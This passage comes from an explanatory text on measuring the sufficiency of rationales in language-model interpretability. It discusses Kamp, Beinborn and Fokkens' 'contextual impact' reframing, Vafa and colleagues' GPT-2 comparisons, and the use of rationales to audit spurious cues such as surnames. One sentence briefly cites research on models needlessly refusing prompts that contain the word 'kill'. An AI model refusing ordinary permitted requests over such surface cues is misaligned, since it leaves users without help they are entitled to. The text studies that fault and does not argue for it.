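Researchers often measure sufficiency by subtracting the model's confidence given the rationale from its confidence given the full text. A score near zero is supposed to mean that the rationale is informative. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this interpretation on rationales marked by people, measuring confidence as the probability of the correct label. They fine-tuned four small language models on six datasets and also trained versions to put more attention on the marked words.

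Rationales with scores near zero did not reliably help the models learn. The models often did best on texts with high scores, where the full text gave the correct label much more probability than the rationale did. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the highest scores to the 10% with the lowest, using the task where training on rationales had helped each model most. Accuracy on the high-scoring texts was 62 percentage points higher for BERT and 75 points higher for GPT-Neo, but only 9 and 1 points higher for the other two models. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score largely captures the effect of the words outside the rationale, and rename it "contextual impact".

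Part of this difference follows from the arithmetic. A score of .8 is possible only if the full text gives the correct label a probability of at least .8, which makes the prediction right, and a score of −.8 only if that probability is at most .2, which makes it wrong. A simpler argument for the new name is that the score is zero whether both probabilities are .95 or both are .40, so it can't show how informative the rationale is by itself.

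Sufficiency is even less useful for comparing methods that guarantee it, as all seven methods that Vafa and colleagues compared on GPT-2 did. A 38-token rationale is as good as a seven-token one if sufficiency is the only criterion. Comparing how much confidence each rationale preserves would often favour the longer ones, just as {1,3,4} preserves more than {1,2} in the four-token example.

Vafa and colleagues compared the lengths of rationales and counted the tokens that came from distractor sentences. The distractor test assumes that a sentence GPT-2 didn't need for its prediction also had no effect on how it processed the prompt. GPT-2 made the same prediction without the distractor, but the distractor could still have affected that processing when it was present.

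### Finding a bad cue and ruling one out

Rationales are well suited to finding spurious cues. Suppose a model that screens job applications predicts "reject" when given only an applicant's surname. One run is enough to show this, and the result is a good reason to investigate, even if the model treats full applications differently. The developer can then change the surname in the full application and see whether the prediction changes. The research on needless refusals followed the same two steps with the word "kill".

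The surname may have influenced the prediction even if a rationale omits it. Another rationale of the same size might include it, or removing it from the full application might change the prediction, as with token 4. An auditor would need to vary the surname both alone and in combination with other details, since its effect may depend on them.

Omitted words can still influence a prediction even when the rationale is robustly sufficient, meaning that the prediction stays the same under every permitted replacement of those words. In the earlier example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two integers is positive, the 3 in the input (3, 2) is a robust rationale by itself. But if the 3 were replaced by a negative number, the omitted 2 alone would determine the output.
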